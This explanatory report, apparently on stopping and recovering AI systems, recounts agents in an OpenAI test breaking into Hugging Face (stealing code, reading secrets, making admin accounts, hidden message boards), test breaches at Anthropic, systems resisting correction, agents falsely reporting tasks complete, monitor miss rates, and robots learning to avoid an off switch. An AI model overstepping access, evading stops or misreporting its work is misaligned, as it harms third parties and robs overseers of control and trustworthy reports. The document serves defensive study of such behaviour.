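| OpenAI begins stopping the test | 19 July, 17:37 |
| OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 20 July |
| OpenAI discloses its role | 21 July |

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face kept going for about 57 hours after the first leak. They stopped only after Hugging Face cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). OpenAI didn't order the agents to stop during that time because it didn't know about the attack. Its alert came almost six days after the last recorded action. The times of the first and last actions come from Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes.

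Accounts differ on when Hugging Face detected the attack, so it is harder to tell which part of the delay was longest there. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which puts detection on about 11 July. But in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. Most of the delay was in containing the attack if the Journal is right, or in noticing it if detection came on Monday.

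The second reading fits noze's account of the alarms. Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but the company didn't connect them or raise their priority as it should have. The agents were also working over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

About 5,000 of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed took place on 12 and 13 July. They included the download of the company's private source code, which began shortly before 1 a.m. on the 13th.

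Hugging Face also lost time when it began analysing the attack, though it hasn't said how much. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and did in hours what it says would usually take days. A defender can avoid this delay by choosing and testing such a model before an incident.

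OpenAI learned of its own role in the break-in at Hugging Face almost by accident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found in a separate investigation of its own network. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them, according to an OpenAI conference talk recounted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). The exchange took place four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and a week after the agents' last recorded action.

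### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The alert on 19 July concerned a different intrusion, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took full control of a host machine. At 17:34 they captured a "flag", the proof that they had solved a test problem.

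OpenAI's timeline doesn't show when a person first read the alert or when someone ordered the stop, so the 5 hours and 34 minutes can't be divided between detection and decision. It also doesn't give the time the last run ended, so the interruption latency is unknown.

Cleaning up after the agents took longer still. During the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of programs the agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used as message boards and removed 22 administrator accounts. One of those accounts remained for more than seven hours after responders began stopping the runs. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using this family of research models was shut down. OpenAI later found another saved version of the model still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

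No outside investigator has published an account of this response. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The times from 19 July onward therefore come from OpenAI's own report.

### Two very different cases at Anthropic

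Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that three Claude models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems, so the effects may have continued after the test ended.

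The earliest tests took place between three and four months before the disclosure. Those dates alone don't show when each breach ended or when Anthropic noticed it. The company might have missed the breaches for months, or found them quickly and taken months to investigate.

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June was much faster. The government ordered it, Anthropic controlled the servers, and the cutoff applied to everyone, so the company didn't have to find the users concerned. Anthropic released the model to the public on 9 June and received the order on 12 June. It reportedly had 90 minutes to comply, which was a deadline, not a measurement of how long the withdrawal took. It is also unclear when officials first learned of the safeguard bypass behind the order, so outsiders can't calculate the time from first sign to stop.

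Restoring access took much longer than the time allowed for removing it. The New York Times reported on 26 June that the government had loosened its restrictions on the related Mythos model. According to Perez, Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 30 June and made it available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. It first had to train a classifier to block the bypass.

### What 1,213 incidents record

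Perez's study covers a much wider range of AI failures. He used a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, which held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classify the remaining 1,400, each without access to the other's answers.

Both models decided whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements using rules he had set beforehand and decided the hard cases himself. He removed 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

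Nobody stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or about 80%. Perez counted only stops that interrupted a deployment while it was causing harm. For example, a security robot collided with a small child at a California shopping mall in 2016, and the mall took its robots off patrol within days. Perez coded the incident as having no stop because the harm was already complete.

In 340 of the 972 cases, someone had a stop available and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but either the technology or the authority to use it was missing. The missing element depended heavily on the kind of system:

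| Kind of system | Incidents | Share stopped | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces output or reacts to its surroundings | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Acts on its own over several steps | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

Of the 30 autonomous systems that lacked a technical means of stopping, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents. The finding that agents usually lack one is therefore weak evidence about agents like OpenAI's. Perez found only two systems that actively resisted a stop: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the Grok chatbot, which in 2025 kept inserting an unprompted political topic into its answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

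Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cutoff inside the system. The rest came from companies, government agencies, courts or the providers of the underlying services. The results cover whether a stop happened but not how long it took, so they don't show how long these institutions took to decide.

The 80% figure is a poor estimate for AI systems in general because the database contains only reported incidents. Cases in which an operator stopped a system before it did any harm are unlikely to appear in it. The database also has a May 2026 cutoff, which excludes the summer's break-ins.

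The coding is uncertain too. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of the retained incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Adjusted for chance, agreement was 0.46 and 0.32 respectively, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Perez notes that this scale can understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five.

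The number of cases classed as missing authority is large partly because of a coding rule. Perez treated deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, although he accepts that platforms can't reliably screen such material in advance. If that inability were coded as a technical limit, many of these cases would be classed as technical instead.

### Why people disagree about when to step in

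Deciding to stop an AI system can take a long time even when the evidence is already on screen. The person on call has to judge whether strange behaviour is dangerous, a harmless mistake or part of the job, and stopping the system wrongly may destroy hours of work. Two careful people may also decide to stop it at different times.

In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) tested this with the record of one coding job. A Claude agent had taken 56 actions to fix a bug in an astronomy software library, struggling for much of the run. Three trained annotators with the same written instructions separately marked each action where someone should have told the agent to pause, reconsider its approach or explain what it was unsure about.

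Three annotators marked 8, 6 and 15 actions as places to intervene. No action appeared on all three lists, and only six appeared on two. Their agreement on where to intervene was 0.047, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One annotator called for four pauses, another for one and the third for none.

Using language models as judges didn't settle when to intervene. Modgil gave three models the same instructions and compared their choices with one annotator's. The comparison used F1, which combines the share of marked moments a judge finds with the share of its interventions that are correct. A judge that scores 50% on both has an F1 of 0.5.

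The smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, never intervened. Modgil puts the larger models' F1 scores at roughly 0.17 to 0.40, but most of the individual results in the paper are 0.22 or lower. Results also varied between sweeps with the same settings. Claude asked the agent to reconsider 6 times in one sweep and 13 times in another, and its F1 fell from 0.545 to 0.222. A low score doesn't prove that a model judged badly, because the other two annotators would also have scored poorly against the first annotator's answers.

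Another detector in the study estimated how frustrated a human programmer would be in the agent's position and called for an intervention when the estimate reached a set level. According to a later correction, the detector had no way to register recovery, so the estimate could only rise, and the detector kept firing once the estimate reached that level. It fired on 39% to 83% of actions across five runs. Modgil had first taken this as a sign that the agents never recovered from difficulty. An operator who bases an alarm on a running total should check that the total can also fall.

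This was one run with three annotators. The agent eventually fixed the bug, so it isn't clear that interrupting it would have helped. People might agree much more readily about stopping an agent that was breaking into another company. It seems safer to base an automatic stop on a specific event, such as a sandboxed agent reaching the public internet, than on an impression that the work is going badly.

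### Automatic stops and false alarms

After the attack, OpenAI expanded its automatic monitoring of models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and should pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. Its eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

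OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it made that claim after it knew what to look for, and staff had already received an alert on 27 June. The new rule for responding to alerts may matter more than the monitoring. The responders in June confirmed that agents were misusing Artifactory, so they probably couldn't have dismissed the alert as false, and under the rule they would have had to pause the test.

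Automatic stopping removes the delay of waiting for a person, but any detector that monitors a very large number of runs will produce many false alarms. Suppose an operator has a million runs, ten of them dangerous. A detector with 90% recall catches nine of the ten. If it also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of safe runs, it stops about 1,000 of those, so fewer than one in a hundred of its stops are justified.

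| False-alarm rate | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | About 10 | 47% |

Even a hundredfold improvement leaves slightly more false stops than true ones, because dangerous runs are so rare in this example. The operator could make the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more of the ten dangerous runs.

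A recall of 90% may also be optimistic. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. According to Axios, the monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Running it again might catch some of the other twelve, but probably not the 20 it always missed.

### Pausing before deciding

False alarms waste less work if the automatic response is a brief pause. Suppose ending a run loses eight hours of work, while pausing it for a check loses half an hour. If 1,000 safe runs were flagged, ending them all would lose 8,000 hours. Pausing them would lose 500 hours, or 580 if the check wrongly ended ten of them.

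Checking about 1,000 alarms at half an hour each would take roughly 500 hours of staff time. A reviewer who sees more than 100 false alarms for every real one may start clearing alarms out of habit. If reviewers wrongly cleared a third of the nine dangerous runs, only six would end.

Whether staff pause the agents before or after checking the activity also matters. OpenAI's rule allows the activity to continue while staff decide, and its two 30-minute targets could add up to an hour. On 11 July, agents posted live Hugging Face credentials to their message board 26 minutes after the first leak. Later that day, they went from preparing a second attack method to running commands on a production server in 36 minutes. Pausing the agents first would have kept them from continuing while people investigated.

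A mistaken pause does less damage when it is narrow. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells a control that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, according to Axios. Halting one session on weak evidence is easier to justify than halting every agent a customer uses. For something as serious as an agent escaping its sandbox, a wider automatic pause makes sense because waiting could do far more harm than a false alarm.

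Some limits, such as a cap on effort, can be enforced without judging what an agent intends. Capping the effort spent on tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved would probably have kept many agents off the message board. Those tasks were 198 of ExploitGym's 898, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. Agents could also become more likely to join in the longer they worked. But OpenAI had given some agents very large budgets to measure the most its models could do, so a cap would have made the test less informative.

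When an alarm proves real, pausing the agents isn't always enough. During the attack, agents installed programs on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Pausing the agents at OpenAI would have cut off new commands, but the programs would have kept checking until Hugging Face removed them.

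## What happens to unfinished actions and training runs

Suppose the online shop's agent is paying five suppliers when someone orders a stop. The first two payments have settled, so those suppliers have their money. The agent has sent the third to the payment company but has received no answer. It has prepared the fourth, so the payment company has checked the details, set the money aside and is waiting for a final instruction. The agent hasn't begun the fifth.

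| Payment | State | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | Settled | Leave them if they are correct, and ask for the money back if they aren't |
| Third | Sent but unconfirmed | Query it, and don't send it again |
| Fourth | Prepared | Cancel it and release the money |
| Fifth | Not begun | Remove it from the queue |

The right response depends on whether an action has passed its commit point. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) defines this as the point after which a tool can no longer revoke the action by itself. An email passes it when the mail service accepts it for delivery. The first two payments have passed their commit points, the last two haven't, and the shop doesn't know whether the third has.

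The harness's record isn't enough to sort the payments into these states, because Khan, like Joshi, found that an action can take effect after a run appears to have stopped. The shop should look up each payment separately in the payment company's records, even if the agent sent all five as one batch, because a batch can fail halfway through.

### The unconfirmed payment

The payment company may not have replied because the request never arrived, because it made the payment but its reply was lost, or because it is still processing the request. The shop can't tell which of these happened.

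An obvious approach is to check the company's list of payments and send the request again if the payment isn't there. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how well AI agents do this. Li built six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and made some requests fail in ways the agent couldn't see directly. The study covered nine recent models and 25,930 runs. The table shows how often the strongest models carried out an action twice, despite instructions to do everything exactly once.

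| What happened to the original request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the answer got lost | 0.5% |
| The service was still processing it | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

The models usually checked for the first action before trying again, which prevented a duplicate when that action was already visible. When the service was still processing the first request, they found nothing and sent a second one, and both went through.

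A more careful model can't solve this by checking alone, because a lost request and one that will arrive in an hour look the same to the agent for that hour. If the agent resends after ten minutes when the request is lost, it will also resend when the request is only delayed, and the supplier will get two payments.

Waiting works if the company guarantees a maximum processing time. If it finishes every payment within 90 seconds and new payments take up to two minutes to appear in its list, the shop can rely on the list after three and a half minutes. But Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

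A request identifier, which programmers call an idempotency key, is a more reliable solution. The agent attaches a unique identifier to the payment request, and the company carries out at most one payment for each identifier. A second request with the same identifier returns the result of the first. When Li changed the simulated services so that every action accepted an identifier, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining case, the agent had left the identifier off its first attempt or changed it on the second.

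If the original payment request was lost, resending it with the same identifier will make the payment, even if someone has just ordered the agent to stop paying. After a stop, the shop should therefore ask the payment company about the identifier and resend the request only after deciding that the payment should go ahead.

Identifiers also expire. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) catches duplicates for 24 hours by default. If the shop spent three days investigating and then resumed the job, the service would treat the repeated request as a new payment. Some halts last much longer, as the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 did. The same design calculates each identifier from selected details of the request. If the invoice number isn't one of them, the service could treat two genuine payments of the same amount to the same supplier as duplicates and block the second.

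Revoking the agent's credential may not stop the third payment either. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes services that check permission only when they accept a request from services that check again when they carry it out. Only the second kind would reject a payment it had already accepted. With the first kind, the shop has to ask the company to cancel the payment, and the company may not offer that option.

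It is therefore sensible for the shop to query the third payment by its identifier. If the company has paid, the payment is settled. If the company is still processing it, the shop can ask for a cancellation or wait. If the company has no record and its published time limit has passed, the payment never happened. In any other case it stays "unknown", and a member of staff has to call the company.

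Simple written rules may be good enough for recovery. Zhu and colleagues compared a planner, which searches several moves ahead, with three simpler methods on 37 simulated recovery problems. Each of the four methods reached a verifiably safe completion in 28 of them. In a separate test, two language models did so in 30 of 58 cases with the planner's advice and in 9 of 58 with only the evidence. That test didn't include advice from simple rules, so it doesn't show that the models needed a planner. The software also had a complete list of each request's possible outcomes, which a real operator wouldn't have.

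The agent's own report is a poor substitute for any of these checks. Li's agents reported that the task was complete in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

### Preparing before committing

The fourth payment is easy to cancel because the payment company separates preparing a payment from committing it. A post on Pan's blog, tianpan.co, recommends this separation for irreversible actions. The tool prepares the action, checks that the agent still has permission, and only then commits it. A stop order withdraws the permission, so anything prepared but not yet committed fails the check.

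The company has to do the final permission check itself, as part of committing the payment. If the harness checks the permission and then sends the instruction, a stop order could arrive between those two steps, and the payment would still go through.

Prepared actions also tie up money and other resources. If nobody cancels the fourth payment, the shop can't spend the money set aside for it. Each prepared action should therefore have an expiry time, after which the company releases the money automatically.

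*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a whole job. Its software holds back messages and irreversible actions until all the steps that belong together are ready and no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. If the job stops before then, the software discards what it has held back and tries to reverse the actions already carried out. The method depends on people classifying each action correctly, because the software carries out an irreversible action immediately if it is labelled as reversible.

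### Reversing settled payments

A compensating action reverses the effect of one already completed, such as by issuing a refund. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) developed the idea for databases, where long transactions held on to resources and delayed shorter ones. The paper proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. The database then guarantees that either all the smaller transactions succeed or compensating transactions make up for those already completed.

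The five payments don't need that guarantee, because the suppliers are independent of one another. If the first two payments are correct, reversing them because the other three didn't go out would harm two suppliers for no benefit. A saga makes more sense when a half-finished job is worse than one never started, as when an agent moves a customer's record by deleting it from one database and adding it to another.

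Settled actions may still be wrong. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) considers transactions that looked valid to the system but turned out to be mistakes for reasons outside it. If the shop's agent had paid a forged invoice, the payment company's records would show an ordinary payment, so someone at the shop would have to find the mistake.

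How far an action can be reversed depends on the tool. The post on tianpan.co suggests recording one of three classes for every tool before an agent uses it:

- **Reversible:** the tool offers an exact opposite, such as deleting a draft or voiding a pending charge.
- **Compensable:** no exact opposite exists, but another action makes up for the first, such as a refund or a correction email.
- **Irreversible:** nothing makes up for it, as with a published article that search engines have indexed, or files deleted without a backup.

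Pan argues that the person who connects a tool should classify its actions by whether they can be reversed and write the reversing actions, because the model can't reliably determine whether, for example, an email can be recalled. Irreversible actions should wait for a person's approval.

Even a successful compensation can't change what happened before it. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate, because the customer had still paid twice until the refund arrived. A supplier might refuse to return the money or might have already spent it. The refund request can also time out, leaving the shop with another unconfirmed action, so the request needs its own identifier.

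The order of reversals matters too. Zhu and colleagues don't allow their software to reverse a step while anything that depends on it is still in place or pending. If a supplier has scheduled a delivery because of the payment, the shop should cancel the delivery before asking for a refund.

If the shop stopped the agent by revoking its credential, the agent can't send refunds. The shop then needs a separate account for recovery, ideally one that can issue refunds but not new payments. It should also finish the stop before it starts reversing anything. Otherwise, staff won't be able to tell from the payment log which entries are authorised corrections and which are actions still coming from the agent.

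The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered a way to roll back an agent's actions.

### Finishing a step or cutting it short

An immediate stop can leave the result of an action unknown. If the harness stops a second after sending the third payment, it can't receive the response. Suppose each payment takes two seconds to confirm and the agent sends one every ten seconds. A stop at a random moment then has a one in five chance of leaving a payment unconfirmed. Stopping 1,200 such agents at once would leave about 240 unconfirmed payments for staff to trace.

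Machine designers deal with a similar problem. The standard IEC 60204-1, which covers electrical equipment on machines, defines three stop categories, summarised in Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*. According to *Stop Category*, a page from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, designers may use only categories 0 and 1 to respond to danger. The table adds the closest equivalents for an AI agent, which the standard doesn't cover.

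| Category | What the machine does | Closest equivalent for an agent | Suitable in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power immediately | End its processes and revoke its credentials at once | Yes |
| 1 | Stops in a controlled way, then loses power | Finish or undo the current step, then end its processes and revoke its credentials | Yes |
| 2 | Stops in a controlled way and keeps its power | Pause the harness and leave the credentials valid | No |

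By this comparison, pausing alone is the wrong response to a serious danger, because the agent keeps everything it needs to start acting again. A pause is still useful while staff check a doubtful alarm. If the alarm looks real, the operator can keep the agent paused and revoke its credentials, which removes its access but preserves its working state for investigators.

Category 1 corresponds to a graceful stop. For the five payments, the harness would block new tool calls, wait a few seconds for a response about the third payment, and then shut down.

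Finishing a step is safer than interrupting it when the step is short, the half-finished result would be worse than the finished one, and the step itself isn't causing the harm. Installing new software on a group of servers often meets these conditions, as Knight Capital's incomplete update showed.

Interrupting a step is better than letting it finish when the step itself is harmful, as when an agent is copying another company's source code, or when the system can clean up by itself. Many databases automatically discard a group of changes if it is interrupted, so an operator can stop them partway without leaving the database partly updated.

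A graceful stop needs a time limit, because a step that never finishes would otherwise block it. When the limit passes, the operator or the software should switch to an immediate stop and add whatever was under way to the list of unconfirmed actions.

### Replacing a task without losing its useful work

Sometimes a person wants to stop what an agent is doing but keep part of the work. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has started to change a program's interface when the user asks it to leave the interface alone. The plan is now obsolete, but the model has already processed the program's code, which the new plan also needs.

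Inference servers cache the intermediate results of processing a text so that they don't have to process it again for every new word. When the plan changes, ordinary servers cancel the old request and start another. The server may then lose useful cached results, and it may still deliver output from the cancelled request. In 18 trials on vLLM, a widely used inference server, programs received 170 tokens (short pieces of text) from requests that had already been cancelled.

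Zhang and colleagues, who work at the chip company NVIDIA, modified vLLM so that every piece of output carries a version number. Their system, RETIRE, replaces a task in five steps:

1. It makes the new version the current one, and the server rejects any further output from the old version.
2. It stops the old version's remaining computation at the next safe point.
3. It finds the part of the cache that both versions share and checks that the old version can no longer change it.
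4. It starts the new version from that point.
5. It frees the old version's memory once nothing is using it.

The old version loses its authority in the first step, before its computation ends. Anything it produces afterwards has an outdated version number, so the server can discard it. This is faster than waiting for the whole computation to stop and doesn't depend on how long that takes.

In paired tests with 90% overlap between the old and new instructions, RETIRE cut the typical wait for the new version's first token by 17.1%, from about 1.13 seconds to 0.95 seconds. In a separate test of long inputs, the time to shut off the old computation fell from 3.2 seconds to 0.13 seconds.

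The largest difference appeared when users interrupted repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues took the busiest two minutes from a month of coding-agent records, which included 24 interruptions, and replayed the timing with artificial prompts. The ordinary server delivered 40,499 obsolete tokens, and only three of the nine final versions made progress. With RETIRE, the server delivered no obsolete tokens, all nine versions progressed, and useful output was produced about 5.5 times as fast. During normal work, the extra checks slowed text generation by about 1%.

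Most of these comparisons used only three to five pairs of runs, and the developers tested their own system. Ordinary caching was just as fast when the new request arrived immediately and the server had plenty of free memory.

RETIRE controls what the inference server sends out, but it leaves outside actions to the software running the agent. If a payment request has already reached the payment company, changing the version number on the inference server won't recall it. The company could similarly reject payments from an outdated version of a task, but only if it hadn't yet carried them out.

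### How much work a stopped training run loses

Training a large model means adjusting its weights over many steps, usually on thousands of synchronized chips. If one chip fails, the whole run may stop. Engineers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the run's state, so that they can restart from the last one and lose only the work done since then.

Saving too often wastes time, while saving too rarely means losing more work in each failure. If a save takes *δ* minutes and the run saves every *T* minutes, saving uses a share *δ*/*T* of the time. If an interruption comes every *M* minutes on average, at a random point between saves, each one costs about *T*/2 minutes, or a share *T*/(2*M*). The sum of the two shares is smallest when they are equal, which gives the standard formula:

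*T* = √(2 × *δ* × *M*)

Meta's training run for Llama 3 used 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Including planned stops would shorten the average gap, so 2.8 hours is a reasonable figure for a run of this kind. If each save takes one minute, the best interval between saves is then about 18 minutes, and a stop without warning loses about nine minutes of training on average.

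Failure rates vary widely among newer runs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses the training of a model on a cluster of 504 chips in late 2025, where a run ended abnormally every 56.2 hours on average. *PHOENIX* (2026) cites a report that runs with about 100,000 chips fail roughly every 18 minutes. The table applies the formula to all three, assuming each save takes one minute.

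| Run | Average time between interruptions | Best interval between saves | Time lost to saving and repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 504 chips, 2025 | 56.2 hours | 82 minutes | 2.4% |
| Similar to Llama 3 | 2.8 hours | 18 minutes | 11% |
| About 100,000 chips | 18 minutes | 6 minutes | 33% |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that interruptions are rare compared with saves and leaves out the time needed to restart. *PHOENIX* describes runs in which each recovery held up the whole job for about ten minutes and saves were usually about 33 minutes apart. With a failure every 18 minutes, most attempts would fail before the next save, so runs of this size need ways to replace failed machines without restarting everything.

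Lablup measured actual stops. Saving a checkpoint took roughly 18 to 32 seconds, but for most of the period the run saved only every 134 minutes, about three times the best interval. On average, each of the 23 abnormal endings lost 0.98 hours of training, and reloading the checkpoint and data took another 33 minutes.

These figures describe accidents, but an operator who orders a stop can save first. Lablup found that operators who ended a run shortly after a checkpoint lost only three to six minutes of work, compared with two to three hours in some unexpected failures. Stopping ordinary training gracefully takes about half a minute longer than stopping it immediately, and during that time the model is only processing stored text. Even an immediate stop usually loses minutes or hours of a run that lasts weeks, so the lost work is a weak reason to hesitate when something looks wrong.

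### Training that acts on the outside world

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts its weights according to how well it did. If the tasks involve live tools, each attempt may send real messages, change real files or spend real money.

A checkpoint can restore the model's weights and the state of the training program, but it can't undo changes to the outside world. Restoring an earlier checkpoint would not have removed the programs that OpenAI's agents installed on Hugging Face's servers, for example. Similarly, *Cordon* (2026), a design for agents in ordinary use, can roll back changes to local files but has to delay, audit or compensate for anything that leaves the system.

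Suppose 64 copies of a model are training with a live email account, and each sends one message a minute. The run stops nine minutes after its last checkpoint. When engineers restart it from that checkpoint, the restored training state has no record of the 576 messages sent in those nine minutes, and the model may send similar ones again.

Request identifiers are less useful here than they were for the supplier payments, because they catch only exact repeats of a request. A restarted training run usually makes new random choices, so the model may write a different email to the same person. The mail service would receive that email as a new request with a new identifier.

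The safest approach is to train with simulated tools, which engineers can reset along with the model. If training has to use live tools, a separate program should record every outside action and keep that record when the run goes back to a checkpoint. Stopping immediately also makes more sense here than in ordinary training, because the model could keep acting on the outside world while the system saves a checkpoint. Engineers can prevent this and still save the checkpoint by blocking the tools first.

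### Interruptions that don't distort learning

Interruptions can also change what a model learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. The robot gets more reward for fetching, but when it rains, people switch it off and carry it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it may learn to stay indoors. In other situations, it might learn to disable the off switch.

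A numerical example from the paper, applied here to the robot, shows how this happens. Sorting earns 0.9 points a step, fetching earns 1, and an interrupted step earns nothing. The robot values early rewards more, so each step counts half as much as the one before it. Without interruptions, fetching is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 points and sorting is worth 1.8. But if people interrupt at least half of the steps outside, fetching is worth no more than 1.75, and a robot that counts the interruptions will prefer to sort.

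Orseau and Armstrong wanted the robot to obey each interruption but keep learning as if there would never be another. They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own behaviour. At each step, the robot follows an imposed policy with probability *θ* × *I* and its own policy otherwise. *I* depends on the situation and marks where an interruption should happen, while *θ* limits how often it takes effect.

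The robot's own policy is safely interruptible if, for any choice of *I* and any imposed policy, there is some way of raising *θ* towards 1 so that the robot's own policy eventually becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions.

Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, passes this test. It estimates the value of an action by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best next action, whether or not the robot then takes it. Suppose fetching earns 1 point now, and the next step is worth 2 points if the robot carries on but only 1 if someone interrupts it. With a discount factor of ½, Q-learning values fetching at 1 + ½ × 2 = 2 in both cases, so fetching remains the robot's highest-valued action.

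Sarsa, a closely related method, fails because it uses the next action that the robot actually takes. If people interrupt half the time, the average value of the next step is 1.5, and Sarsa calculates 1 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75. This is less than the 1.8 points for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having the robot update its estimate with an action chosen by its own policy instead of the one that the interruption forced on it.

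The proofs for these two methods rest on strong assumptions. The robot's world must have a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and the robot must try every action in every situation infinitely often. The result also applies only in the long run, so it doesn't limit what the robot might learn in the meantime. It assumes that the designers have specified the right rewards; a robot with the wrong goal would learn to pursue it without any bias from being interrupted.

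Another condition is that the robot must sometimes ignore the button so that it can explore enough, which is awkward for anyone who needs a dependable stop. Under one schedule in the paper, with its constant set to 1, the robot would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. A second schedule, which counts visits to each situation separately, reduces this to 0.1% after a million visits to a situation. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the probability of obeying the button could rise faster.

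They also weren't sure the result would extend to methods that adjust a policy directly. Policy-gradient methods are of this kind, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists them, along with Sarsa, as not safely interruptible, though a simple change can sometimes fix them. Developers commonly use policy-gradient methods to train language models, so the proof for Q-learning gives little assurance about today's agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that when several agents are trained together, interruptions may also change the joint policy they learn.

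Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted attempts from the training data is likely to introduce its own bias. For example, a stop at a random moment is more likely to catch a long task than a short one, so deletion would remove a larger share of the long tasks. Scoring unfinished attempts as failures would be no better, because the model would learn that long tasks tend to go badly.

Their method also doesn't cover stops that the agent can predict, such as a shutdown at 2:00 every night. People would want the agent to accept the interruption but also plan for it, for example by not starting a payment at 1:59. An agent that learns as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to plan for interruptions, and Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled stops may need a completely different solution.

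## What to record at the halt and when to resume

A halt record describes the system's condition when it was stopped. The person who restarts the shop's payment run may not be the one who stopped it, and may begin hours after the agent's memory has gone. The record should let that person work out what the agent had done, what could still happen and why somebody wanted it stopped.

Most of the fields below are a proposal, because none of the binding texts in Perez's survey fully specifies what to preserve. The table applies them to the five supplier payments, using invented details. The last column shows what the EU AI Act would require of a high-risk system, though the shop's agent probably isn't one.

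| Field | Entry for the payment run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stop order | Finance manager, 18:00:00 UTC, through the stop page, after a supplier reported a forged invoice | Proposal |
| When each part stopped | Harness 18:00:02, payment credential 18:00:05, last outside effect still unknown | Article 12 requires start and end times, but only for remote biometric identification |
| Versions | Exact model version, harness version, settings and standing instructions | Proposal |
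| Context | Copy of everything the model had in front of it, with its location and a code to detect changes | Proposal |
| Tool calls | Payments 1 and 2 settled, 3 unconfirmed, 4 prepared, 5 not begun, each with its request identifier | Article 12 in part, where an event helps to identify a risk |
| Credentials | Payment key revoked, its open session closed, supplier-database login still valid | Proposal |
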